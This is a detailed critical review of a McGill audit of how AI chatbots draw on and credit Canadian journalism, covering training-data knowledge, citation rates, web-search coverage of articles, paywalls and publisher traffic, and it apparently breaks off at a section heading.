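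The project was also an experiment in doing research with AI. Bridgman and Owen used AI tools, mainly Claude, at every stage, including designing the study, analysing the results, drafting the text and making the graphics. They say one or both of them reviewed, tested and verified all the code and content.

Claude was thus both a subject of the audit and its main tool. This overlap matters most in the web-search test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly all the questions and then answered them alongside its competitors. Questions in its own phrasing might suit its searches slightly better. Nothing in the audit suggests this happened, but using a different model to write the questions would have removed the doubt.

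The queries and the automated coding cost about US$252, of which US$115 went to OpenAI. The total excludes the researchers' time and the Observatory's collection of posts, but it is low enough for a newsroom or a regulator to run such a test regularly.

The Department of Canadian Heritage, which is responsible for the Online News Act, partly funds the Observatory and the research network behind the audit through its Digital Citizen Initiative. This connection is relevant because the audit's conclusions favour further regulation of AI companies, though nothing in its design suggests that the department influenced it.

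### Errors in the published text

The most serious inconsistency concerns the flagship models in the web-search test. The researchers collected a pilot sample of 407 flagship answers and compared them with the economy models' answers on four outcomes. In a footnote they report no significant differences, with every p-value above 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.) Their methods section contradicts this:

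| Outcome | p-value |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the article | 0.083 |
| Naming the source | 0.082 |
| Coverage of paywalled articles | 0.65 |
| Linking to a Canadian news site | below 0.001 |

In the same passage, Bridgman and Owen report that one of the four tests was significant, even after a correction for running several tests at once, and then call the result for linking "non-significant". A p-value below 0.001 is significant by any usual standard, and it passes the correction, which here requires the smallest value to be below 0.05 ÷ 4, or 0.0125. Unless the p-value is a misprint, flagship and economy models linked to Canadian news sites at different rates. Bridgman and Owen do not say which linked more.

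The audit's linking rates therefore apply to the economy models and may be too high or too low for the flagships. The error also weakens the researchers' explanation that each company's search system, which its models share, matters more than the choice of model. For coverage and naming, p-values just above 0.05 in a small pilot do not establish whether the two groups behave alike.

The other slips are minor. In the paragraph on costs, the researchers count 6,044 training-data queries for the four economy models and the same number for the four flagships, which covers only the 1,511 English stories. With the French stories, each group would have answered 9,068. The lower number may be left over from an earlier, English-only version, in which case the US$252 cost may be too low. The results use the full set of answers in both languages. That set should contain 18,136 answers (2,267 stories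 × eight models) but has 18,134, a difference too small to affect any percentage.

The second coding model also processed 3,438 web-search answers. The economy models produced 3,360, and including the whole pilot would bring the total to 3,767, so it is unclear which answers the kappa values for that test describe. This does not change the audit's main percentages, which come from the first round of coding.

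### Models that have since been replaced

Bridgman and Owen warn that their results describe two days in February 2026 and may not hold for later models. Google shut down one of the eight audited models, Gemini 3 Pro, on 9 March, a week before the audit appeared, and released Gemini 4 Argon in October. xAI retired Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast in May, and OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 remain available, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, but the company has since released newer versions of both.

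This makes the audit hard to repeat exactly. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for either of the old Grok models now go automatically to Grok 4.3, so rerunning the audit's code would produce answers from a different model without any error message. Bridgman and Owen offer their questions, code and stored answers on request, so other researchers can still recode the original answers and check the disputed linking result.

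## What the models knew without web search, and what the 82% figure means

The training-data test compares each model's answers about stories from before and after its training cutoff. General knowledge of Canadian politics and clues in the question would help with both groups, so if a model does much better on the earlier stories, it probably learned something about them in training.

If later stories were simply harder, all eight models would get worse from the same date, but their cutoffs fall in six different months, from May 2024 to August 2025. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applies this reasoning to forecasting questions. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability a model gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. GPT-5.1's average worsened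 by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243), while the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, barely better than answering 50% every time.

### The fall in accuracy

GPT-5.2, which coded the McGill answers, classified 74% of the responses to stories from before each model's cutoff as showing at least partial knowledge. Bridgman and Owen also give a figure of 76%, for the economy models and the flagships alike. The two figures are compatible because the 76% is an average of each model's rate, while the 74% appears to pool all the answers. Pooling gives more weight to models with later cutoffs, since more of the stories fell before them. GPT-5 mini, with a rate of 89%, had only about 450 stories from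 before its cutoff, while Claude Haiku 4.5, with a rate of 32%, had about 1,250.

Partial knowledge is an easy standard, and far fewer answers were accurate. Bridgman and Owen compare the 76% partial-knowledge rate with accuracy rates on stories from after the cutoff, which exaggerates the fall because the two measures are different. Accuracy alone fell from 37% before the cutoff to 11% after it for the economy models, and from 48% to 7% for the flagships.

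Even these figures may not be fully comparable, because the audit describes the 37% and 48% as shares of the answers that showed knowledge. If that description is right, only about 28% and 36% of all the earlier answers were accurate, but the fall would still be large.

The flagship models were more accurate than the economy models on stories they could have learned about, and less accurate on stories they could not have. If the flagships were only better at guessing, they should have been more accurate on both. This pattern is the audit's best evidence that the models learned about Canadian events in training.

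Another test supports xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024 for Grok 4, one of the eight models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events since 2021. They chose the questions by hand so that nobody could reliably answer them before the news broke, such as the exact date of an actor's death. Grok 4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024. On later events, its score dropped and the share of questions it declined rose from 6.5% to 77%. The questions came from British and American outlets, however, so the result shows little about whether Grok learned from Canadian ones.

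### Invented answers and refusals

If the coding had picked up only what the models learned in training, almost no answers about later stories would have shown knowledge. For two of the economy models, most of them did:

| Economy model | Showed knowledge, stories before cutoff | Showed knowledge, stories after cutoff | Share of those later answers coded inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini) | 89% | 72% | 69% |
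| Grok (Grok 4 Fast) | 90% | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 94% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 32% | 7% | not reported |

In June 2024, the month after GPT-5 mini's cutoff, a burst water main caused a water crisis in Calgary. GPT-5 mini attributed the crisis to flash flooding and overwhelmed storm drains. GPT-5.2 could still classify such an answer as partial knowledge. Bridgman and Owen found that the models often filled gaps with stock details, such as a funeral that drew "thousands of mourners" or a cabinet shuffle that followed "scandals and controversies", while other answers were too vague to be wrong.

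GPT-5 mini's 89% therefore can't be the share of earlier stories it had learned about, since it must have guessed at some of those too. A standard correction for guessing gives a rough idea of the difference:

share learned = (b − a) ÷ (1 − a)

In this formula, b is the rate of apparent knowledge before the cutoff and a is the rate after it. For GPT-5 mini, the formula gives (0.89 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 61%, and for Grok 4 Fast it gives about 69%. Bridgman and Owen do not make this correction, which assumes that a model guesses as readily about earlier stories it never learned as about later ones. But the correction suggests that the uncorrected rates substantially overstate what these two models had learned.

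The flagships guessed less. ChatGPT's showed apparent knowledge of 24% of the stories from after its cutoff, and Grok's of 41%.

How often a model guesses also depends on its instructions. The audit's standing instruction didn't mention that models could decline to answer. Pęzik and colleagues told their models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half the questions. The models in the audit did invent answers, but they might have invented fewer under a different instruction.

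Claude Haiku 4.5 usually declined to answer. Bridgman and Owen write that its 32% rate reflects a habit of refusing when uncertain, not a lack of training data. Another study suggests that both played a part. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 difficult questions to a range of models and told them that declining was better than being wrong. Haiku got only 16% right, against 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Haiku knew less than the larger models and also guessed less, so a refusal in the audit could mean either that it had not learned about a story or that it had learned something but declined to answer.

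Haiku is not cautious on every test. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, its average hallucination rate was 79.5%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 69.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The comparison is also less reliable for Claude than for the other models, because the audit used earlier cutoffs than Anthropic gives. Anthropic had published its later date for Haiku's training data in 2025, months before the audit. About 43% of the days that the audit treated as too recent for Haiku to know about fall before that date. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share is about 95% by Anthropic's training-data date and about 48% by its date for reliable knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against relying on any stated cutoff, because companies publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable and do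 not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later.

Users of the apps may see more made-up detail than the API results suggest. In their small trial, Bridgman and Owen asked about a January 2026 story involving Donald Trump and an altered map. Through the API, the flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to answer. The ChatGPT app wrote about 350 words of plausible but unverified detail. The Claude app gave a more accurate account, with political context that none of the API answers had. That would be hard to explain if the app's model had been trained on nothing after March 2025, though the app may have had other information.

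### Why there are two figures for missing sources

In the audit, 82% of all 9,227 responses to stories from before the cutoff cited no source. The rate was almost the same for French stories (81%) as for English ones (82%). Of the responses that showed at least partial knowledge, 92% cited no source.

The figures differ because the 82% also covers answers in which the model showed no knowledge or declined. Multiplying out the published percentages gives approximate counts for both groups:

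| Responses to stories from before the cutoff | All | Cited nothing | Mentioned a source in some way |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partial knowledge | 6,828 | 6,282 | 546 |
| No knowledge, or declined | 2,399 | 1,284 | 1,115 |
| Total | 9,227 | 7,566 | 1,661 |

The second row does not appear in the audit and is calculated from rounded figures. By this calculation, about 46% of the responses without knowledge mentioned a source. Because all three percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 51%, provided the audit counted sources the same way for both figures.

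Models were far more likely to mention an outlet when they had no knowledge of a story than when they seemed to have some. Most of these mentions were probably recommendations. Across the whole training-data test, recommendations outnumbered outlets named as sources by nine to one, and Claude made 71% of the recommendations, typically when it could not answer. *KGHaluBench* encourages models that can't answer to help the user find reliable information, which it calls "constructive abstention". This is useful to readers, but it doesn't credit anyone for the content of an answer.

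About two-thirds of the responses outside the 82% showed no knowledge to credit, so the other 18% is not the share that credited a source. The 92% is the better measure of missing credit, though some of the "knowledgeable" answers contained invented details that no newsroom had reported. The remaining 8% includes recommendations and vague phrases such as "Canadian media reported", so the models named an outlet as their source less than 8% of the time.

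### How the 82% became a figure about web search

In the opening summary of the policy brief that accompanies the audit, Bridgman and Owen write that the chatbots provide no attribution 82% of the time when asked about Canadian events "drawn from their training data". This links the figure to the right test, but it could suggest that the models knew about all these events, when about a quarter of the responses showed no knowledge. The brief gives the 92% figure further down and doesn't explain how the two are related.

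The Canadian Press reported the 82% figure correctly on the day of the release. Its story, which the Saskatchewan news site paNOW ran as *AI systems use Canadian journalism but seldom cite media sources* (2026), links the figure to events from the models' training data and gives the web-search results separately.

Three days later, Brier Dudley mistakenly wrote in a Seattle Times column that the models had provided no attribution in 82% of responses "in queries involving web searches". The Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's journalism school reprinted the column, including the error, under the title *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites*. The mistake may have come from the policy brief's summary, where the sentence about web access directly follows the one with the 82% figure.

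Dudley's version conflicts with another figure in the same column. Dudley correctly reports that 52% of responses with web search on had at least one link to a Canadian news site. If a link counts as attribution, at most 48% of those responses could have had no attribution of any kind. The error makes the chatbots look worse at crediting news with web search on, which is when they could most easily give a source.

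### Whether the models learned from Canadian newsrooms

Bridgman and Owen are more cautious in the audit than in the policy brief about what the models had learned. The audit calls the results "consistent with having ingested Canadian news reporting" and says that wire services, Wikipedia and other public text may have contributed. The brief says AI companies have "systematically absorbed the back catalogue of Canadian journalism". The two documents also disagree about Claude. The audit attributes extensive knowledge to all four companies' models, but the brief excludes Claude from the models whose answers it describes as specific enough to point to Canadian journalism.

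The test cannot support the claim about a back catalogue. Its oldest story dates from January 2024 and the latest cutoff is August 2025, so it covers at most 20 months of news, with about three leading stories a day. Newspaper archives go back decades and consist mostly of less prominent articles. AI companies may well have trained on these archives, but Bridgman and Owen did not ask the models about them.

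Many questions also revealed facts, as the one about Rachel Notley's resignation did. One included the fact that Air Canada had come last among North American airlines for punctuality, and another that Ottawa had capped international student admissions for two years. These questions therefore already contained much of the headline that GPT-5.2 checked answers against.

Pęzik and colleagues show how to avoid this. They started with 8,415 questions that a language model had written from news articles and kept about one in five, rejecting any with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. A Canadian version could ask for the name of a witness or an amount of money that only one outlet had reported. Correct answers would be much better evidence that a model had learned from that outlet's reporting, or from text based on it.

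Both groups of questions contained clues, so the before-and-after comparison still supports Bridgman and Owen's conclusion that the models learned about the events in training. But the comparison does not make the 74% a reliable measure of how much they learned.

Bridgman and Owen's case for where the text came from is weaker. They think Canadian journalism is the most plausible main source because most of the stories were domestic. This is more convincing for the French question about a hit-and-run that killed two pedestrians in Montreal's Ahuntsic-Cartierville borough than for the question about the federal student cap. Few people outside Quebec's newsrooms would have had reason to write about the hit-and-run, but the government announced the cap itself, and universities, immigration lawyers and foreign newspapers would all have discussed it. Bridgman and Owen could have reported results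 separately for stories that only Canadian outlets covered, but they did not.

If a model learned a fact from Canadian Press copy, it still learned from Canadian journalism, and the only doubt is which newsroom deserves the credit. Wikipedia articles often rely on news reports, so a fact learned there may also have come from a Canadian reporter, but the AI company did not necessarily copy the reporter's article.

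The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the models had learned about major Canadian events, and at least some of that knowledge very likely came from Canadian news text. The audit does not show how much did, or which publishers it came from. The models' answers alone probably can't show this, but the AI companies could find out because they have the training data.

### Whether a model could name its source from memory

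The 92% figure would be a different kind of criticism if the models had no way to identify where their information came from. Bridgman and Owen describe the failure to name sources as one of "default design, not capability". In the endnote to that passage, however, they call reproducing training information without citing it "a well-documented limitation of current architectures". Their evidence for capability comes from the web-search test, in which the models had pages with addresses to work from.

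Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested whether models could cite training documents without looking anything up. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, three worked examples and asked it to answer questions and cite the title of the document behind each answer. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations were right. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23% of its citations were right. The researchers attribute the better result partly to Wikipedia's article titles, which a model can often guess because most are simply the name of the subject.

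A model can name a newsroom more easily than a document, and a guess would often look right. CBC News probably covered most of the leading national stories in the audit, so a model could add "according to CBC News" to almost any answer and seldom be wrong that CBC had covered the story. Readers could not tell from the phrase what the model had learned from. In the EBU and BBC test, Gemini credited CBC for a claim when none of its listed sources was from CBC.

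Developers can train a model to cite its sources more accurately. Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on documents with their titles attached. On the scientific papers, only 2.4% of its citations were right. They then added synthetic questions and answers that linked facts to titles in both directions, about seven times as much text as the original documents, and the figure rose to 32.6%. Results improved as they added more synthetic text, so this is unlikely to be the limit, but applying the method to all the text used to train a commercial chatbot would be a far larger job.

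Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *DebugLM*. They gave each of five training datasets its own tag and taught two small models to report the tag when a developer asked. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. But the datasets were very different. One held medical conversations and another held multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset from the answers alone about 98% of the time. A developer could tag text by publisher in the same way, but two newspapers' reports on the same interest-rate decision would be much harder to tell apart.

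Another approach is to search the training data after the model has answered. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool looks for passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and returns the matching documents in about 4.5 seconds. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents. Any company with access to its own training data could offer something similar. Researchers at McGill could not search the training data of ChatGPT or Gemini because it is secret.

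A match would show that a newspaper's text was in the training data, which the McGill researchers could only infer. It would not show that the article produced the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes or citations. The tool also misses paraphrases, so it would find nothing for an answer that reports a newsroom's findings in different words.

Even with full access, "the source" of an answer can mean either a document that states a fact or a document that influences the model's prediction of it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) makes this distinction. In experiments with a model of 8 billion weights, the two sets of documents were not always the same. An ordinary text search was better at finding documents that stated the fact than the method the researchers had designed to measure influence. The two sets became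 more similar as models improved.

A news publisher might want credit because its article reported a fact or because the article shaped the model, and the newsroom that deserves credit could differ between the two. Often there will be no single right answer. If 30 outlets reported a resignation, each article may have adjusted the model's weights a little. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes building models so that their predictions can be traced to groups of training examples, which its authors think would be easier than reconstructing the link afterwards. They want widely shared information to be treated as supported by many documents, not as the influence of one. They suggest this tracing could eventually help with licensing and royalties.

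Web search makes attribution much easier but doesn't entirely solve the problem. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that if a retrieved page overlaps with a model's training data, the model can write its answer from its weights and still appear to be using the page. The researchers propose comparing the model's internal activity with and without the page, which can reveal signs of earlier exposure to the text but cannot establish which source a particular answer used. This matters less to a reader, since a link to a page that supports the statement is useful wherever the model got the information.

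With web search off, the chatbot has no retrieved page to cite. A company could have its chatbot state that an answer comes from training and that it can't identify the source, or have it run a search before answering questions about the news. If the company only required the chatbot to name an outlet, the 92% figure would fall, but many of the new credits could be guesses.

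## Whether web-search answers could replace the article

A chatbot with web search on can link to the articles it finds, but it can also give readers much of what those articles report. Bridgman and Owen measured this in the 560 answers to their generic questions, which named no outlet and did not ask for sources. Gemini covered the original article's distinctive reporting in 81% of its answers, Claude in 72%, Grok in 59% and ChatGPT in 54%.

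Each rate comes from 140 answers and has a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points. The difference between Grok and ChatGPT could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between Gemini and ChatGPT is too large for that.

### What counted as coverage

Across the four chatbots, about 66% of the answers covered distinctive reporting, most of them only partially. The table illustrates the levels of coverage with the cancelled condominium project at Cloverdale Mall, the subject of a Toronto Star article in the audit. The facts in the table come from Toronto Life's report on the same cancellation, Sliz's *A mini city planned for Cloverdale Mall has been cancelled* (2025), which the examples treat as the article under test. The sample answers are invented, not chatbot output.

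| Level | Invented answer to a question about malls and condos near Toronto | Share of the 560 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, or topic only | "Several owners of older malls want to build condos on their land, but a weak market has slowed them down." | 33.7% |
| Partial coverage | "At Cloverdale Mall in Etobicoke, the developers cancelled the first phase of a big redevelopment because too few condos sold." | 56.8% |
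| Close paraphrase | "Mattamy Homes and QuadReal cancelled the Clove, a 606-unit project at Cloverdale Mall, after selling 10% of the units. Most projects need 70% before construction can start. Buyers will get their deposits back with interest." | 7.9% |
| Word-for-word reproduction | Passages copied from the article | 1.6% |

About 86% of the answers that the audit counted as covering the reporting did so only partially, which it defines as "not the full story". If only close paraphrase and word-for-word reproduction counted, the share of answers covering the reporting would fall from 66% to 9.5%, or about 53 answers.

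Neither rate is right for every reader. Someone who was only curious about the mall could stop at the partial answer, but someone who had put down a deposit would need to know about the refund. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 count how many of an article's five to eight distinctive facts each answer contained, but they do not report the counts. Those would show whether a typical partial answer had one of those facts or four.

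The facts that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out as distinctive may also have appeared in other outlets, and the audit describes no check for this. The Star's article dates from February 2026, but Toronto Life and the free site blogTO (*Plan to demolish Toronto mall for huge condo development falls flat*, October 2025) had both reported the Cloverdale cancellation in 2025. A chatbot could have found the main facts on either site and covered part of the Star's article without retrieving it.

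The training-data test had a comparison group, the stories published after each model's cutoff, but the web-search test had none. The researchers could also have scored each answer against a second outlet's article on the same event. If the scores were just as high, the answer would be covering the event in general rather than one newsroom's work.

### Whether these answers cost newsrooms visits

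Bridgman and Owen state the consequences for publishers more strongly in some places than in others. In the body of the audit, they write that a reader "could plausibly get the gist of the story" without visiting the site. In the summary, they write that many consumers "would rarely need to visit the source". They go further in announcing the policy brief, saying the answers covered enough "to substitute for the source" in 54% to 81% of cases. They did not observe any readers, so all three claims are inferences from the text of the answers.

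The best evidence on what readers do comes from research on Google's AI Overviews, which the audit did not test. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. People clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages with one.

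People may click less on pages with overviews because of what they searched for. Overviews appear more often for questions, and a person with a simple question may need only a short answer. The difference in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they don't claim that the overviews caused it. They collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after some of the searches, so a collected page might include an overview that the person never saw. Google called the study's methodology "flawed" and its set of queries "skewed", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

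A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of participants in this group and the control group noticed no change or were unsure.

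PPC Land reports that, in the revised results, participants clicked on outside sites 0.37 times per search when an overview appeared and 0.62 times when the extension hid it. The overviews cut these clicks by about 40% (38% in an April draft) and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 73%. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

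Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately, so the lost visits were not just accidental clicks. This finding does not support Google's argument that people who click after seeing an overview are more interested in what they find. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks, so they did little to make up for the loss.

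The effect on a site's total traffic can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions. Google made AI overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. Over the rest of 2024, search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions.

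Agarwal and Sen's figure covers only searches that triggered an overview, whereas the Wikipedia figure also includes visits by people who never saw one. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google has about 90% of the search market. If overviews affected only that part of the traffic, the fall within it would be:

5.45% ÷ (0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 15%

Google showed overviews for only some searches, so the fall for those searches would be larger still. This calculation is rough and may overstate the effect, because Google was introducing overviews in other countries during the same months, but it suggests that 5% and 40% are closer than they look. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that Wikipedia may differ from other sites and that the experiment's volunteers were relatively active internet users.

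Evidence about news sites is weaker. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a survey by the publishers' group Digital Content Next, in which the median publisher's traffic from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that search traffic to news publishers was stable until May 2024 and then declined. But Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, and the paper's data on total traffic cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of generative AI.

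Zhao and Berman also found that large publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers had about 7% fewer visits within six weeks than publishers that had not blocked them. A smaller panel that recorded only human browsing showed a similar but less certain fall. This complicates the case for substitution, because if AI tools only took readers away, blocking them should not have reduced visits. Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots stopped mentioning these publishers, so fewer people thought to go to their sites. Their data on blocking end before May 2024, when chatbots sent publishers very little traffic directly.

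Together, these studies make it likely that AI answers reduce visits to the sites they draw on, and the experiment is strong evidence that Google's overviews do. Chatbots could have a larger effect because their users do not start with a page of search results. The closest evidence comes from another group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, whose searches went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. This group clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because so many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around it.

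The audit's coverage rates do not measure lost visits. Agarwal and Sen compared searches with and without an overview. They did not compare overviews that covered an article closely with ones that barely touched on it, so their results do not show that coverage keeps people from clicking. Bridgman and Owen themselves write that an answer on the general topic can reduce a reader's motivation to visit. If so, newsrooms could lose visits even because of the third of answers that covered nothing distinctive.

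The audit also can't show what the reader would otherwise have done. A person who asks about suburban malls might never have opened the Star's article, or might have read Toronto Life's. In the second case, Toronto Life loses the visit, but the audit would count the chatbot's answer as a substitute for the Star's article. How often a search returns an overview also varies with its subject. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 popular American searches in March and April 2026 and found overviews on 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but on a noticeably smaller share of those about politics, a staple of Canadian news coverage.

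Researchers could test the step directly by giving readers answers with different levels of coverage, offering them the article and recording who opens it.

### Answers that differed from the article

Among the answers that covered an article's reporting, GPT-5.2 coded 51% as diverging from the original article. Bridgman and Owen warn that this measure compares each answer with only one article. An answer that accurately combined several other reports could also count as divergent, so the 51% is not an error rate.

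In the Cloverdale story, a chatbot could differ from the Star's article without making anything up. The audit's question, based on that article, says buyers had taken less than 10% of the units, while Sliz gives the figure as 10% in Toronto Life, and a chatbot might repeat that number. Writing that the developers had cancelled 4,050 units, however, would be an error. That was the number planned for the whole site in 2020, according to blogTO, and the cancelled first phase had 606. The 51% figure does not distinguish between these two cases. A chatbot could also differ from the article by including later news.

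Bridgman and Owen nevertheless write in their conclusion that the answers "often" contained factual errors. The measure does not establish that, and the two coding models agreed only moderately on accuracy in this test. The divergence still matters for substitution, because an answer that gives a different account of events is a worse replacement for the article even if it is correct.

Another way to check an answer is to compare it with the pages it cites. Xu and colleagues did this for AI Overviews, which they split into 98,020 claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. This method tests whether a system reports its sources faithfully, but a faithful summary of a mistaken page would still pass. The 11% total is not comparable with the audit's 51%, which counts whole answers and measures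 them against an article the chatbot may not have read.

### How chatbots covered paywalled articles

The chatbots covered an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of answers for the four paywalled outlets and 70% for the three free ones. Bridgman and Owen conclude that paywalls do not protect content in a competitive news market.

The comparison uses 320 answers about paywalled articles and 240 about free ones. If every answer were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from no effect to a paywall that reduced coverage by about 14 points. The real uncertainty is greater because there were four answers about each article. The two groups also differ in other ways. The free group includes La Presse Canadienne, a wire service whose stories other outlets republish, which should make them easier to find.

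The first of Bridgman and Owen's two explanations for the high rate of coverage is that the same news was available free elsewhere, through wire services, competitors, aggregators or social media. Cloverdale fits this explanation well, since Toronto Life and blogTO had both published the main facts. In an interview for the column that the Local News Initiative reprinted, Bridgman said some models behave like a person who meets a paywall, declines to pay and pieces the story together from free sources.

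If this is the main explanation, a paywall should still protect a story that nobody else has, as Bridgman and Owen say it does. The Logic's specialist reporting would be a natural way to test this. But Bridgman and Owen don't give its coverage rate separately, and they caution against drawing conclusions about individual outlets with only 20 articles from each.

The second explanation is that the search tools reached the paywalled text itself. Bridgman and Owen report that some citation data returned through the APIs listed paywalled addresses, including those of "hard-paywalled niche outlets", alongside extensive word-for-word reproduction. The Logic, the only niche outlet in the sample, covered the finding in Patriquin's *AI chatbots have ‘absorbed’ Canadian journalism* (2026). Patriquin writes that the chatbots "seemingly" accessed the outlet's site, but attributes this to the audit and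 gives no evidence from The Logic's own records.

A paywalled URL in the citation data shows that the search system found the page, but not how much of it the system could read. Long copied passages would be better evidence that it read the full article, because a chatbot could not easily produce them from a headline and a short preview. Bridgman and Owen do not say how many answers contained such passages, or quote any. Only about nine of the 560 generic answers reached the word-for-word level, and those include answers about free articles. Even an exact copy could have come from a cached or syndicated version. The Tow Center faced the same uncertainty when Perplexity identified paywalled National Geographic articles.

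In their list of limitations, Bridgman and Owen call the paywall findings "ambiguous" and say they cannot determine whether the models got through the paywall, used cached or indexed copies, or found the information in free sources. These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different answers.

Bridgman and Owen argue too broadly that the result for the publisher is the same in either case because its journalism is "reproduced without compensation". If a chatbot read only Toronto Life's report, it did not necessarily reproduce anything of the Star's, and the Star may not have been the first to report the news. The remedies also differ, because a publisher could try to stop search tools from reading its subscriber pages, but a better paywall would not stop them from reading a free report on another site. The difference may also matter in court.

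The researchers' small trial of the consumer apps suggests that paywalled articles may be better protected than the 64% implies. Neither the ChatGPT app nor the Claude app reproduced the distinctive reporting of the trial's two paywalled articles, from the Toronto Star and The Logic. If the apps covered such articles 64% of the time, the chance that all four answers would miss that reporting would be about 2%, or somewhat more because both apps answered about the same two articles.

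However, the researchers may have judged the apps by a stricter standard than the API answers. GPT-5.2 coded the API answers regardless of where the chatbot had found the facts. If the API had returned an answer like the Claude app's on Cloverdale, which credited Toronto Life, GPT-5.2 might well have coded it as partial coverage of the Star's article.

A publisher could get better evidence by putting a harmless, unique detail in the subscriber-only part of an article and asking the chatbots about it. If the detail turned up in an answer, the text must have reached the search system somehow, and the publisher's server logs might show whether a crawler had fetched the page. According to the Local News Initiative's reprint, McGill researchers are doing further work on how AI tools get past paywalls.

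## Whether readers were told which newsroom did the reporting

A chatbot that relays a newsroom's reporting can still benefit the newsroom by naming it as the source or sending readers to its site. Bridgman and Owen measured this in three ways, which their own summaries and some press coverage confuse with one another.

If a chatbot answered the question about the Cloverdale story with facts from Toronto Life, named the magazine and linked to its article, the audit would record a link to a Canadian news site and a named Canadian source. It would not record credit for the originating outlet, because the researchers built the question from a Toronto Star article.

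### Three measures and three rankings

The table covers the generic questions with no request for sources. Each chatbot answered 140 of them.

| Chatbot | Linked to any Canadian news site | Named any Canadian source | Credited the originating outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Claude | 66% | not reported separately | 16% |
| Grok | 45% | not reported separately | 7% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 54% | 1% |
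| Average | 52% | 28% | about 7.5% |

The overall average implies that Claude and Grok together named a Canadian source in about 28% of their answers, but either could have been well above or below that. Only Gemini and Claude linked to Canadian news in a majority of responses, although Bridgman and Owen write in their conclusion that most models did.

ChatGPT ranked first among the chatbots for naming a Canadian source, and last for linking and for crediting the originating outlet. It named a Canadian source in 75 or 76 of its 140 answers, but credited the outlet whose reporting the question was based on in only one or two.

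Some of those sources may not have been newsrooms. The audit doesn't define "Canadian source" for this test, though it does define a link to a Canadian news site and a credit for the originating outlet. At least a quarter of ChatGPT's answers named a Canadian source without linking to any of the 76 Canadian news sites on the researchers' list. The count may include bodies such as Statistics Canada, which would explain this. The French version of the audit's key findings describes the same 2% to 54% as the rate for naming "le média d'origine", the originating outlet, which would contradict the 1% to 16% given elsewhere.

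### Whether ChatGPT was the worst

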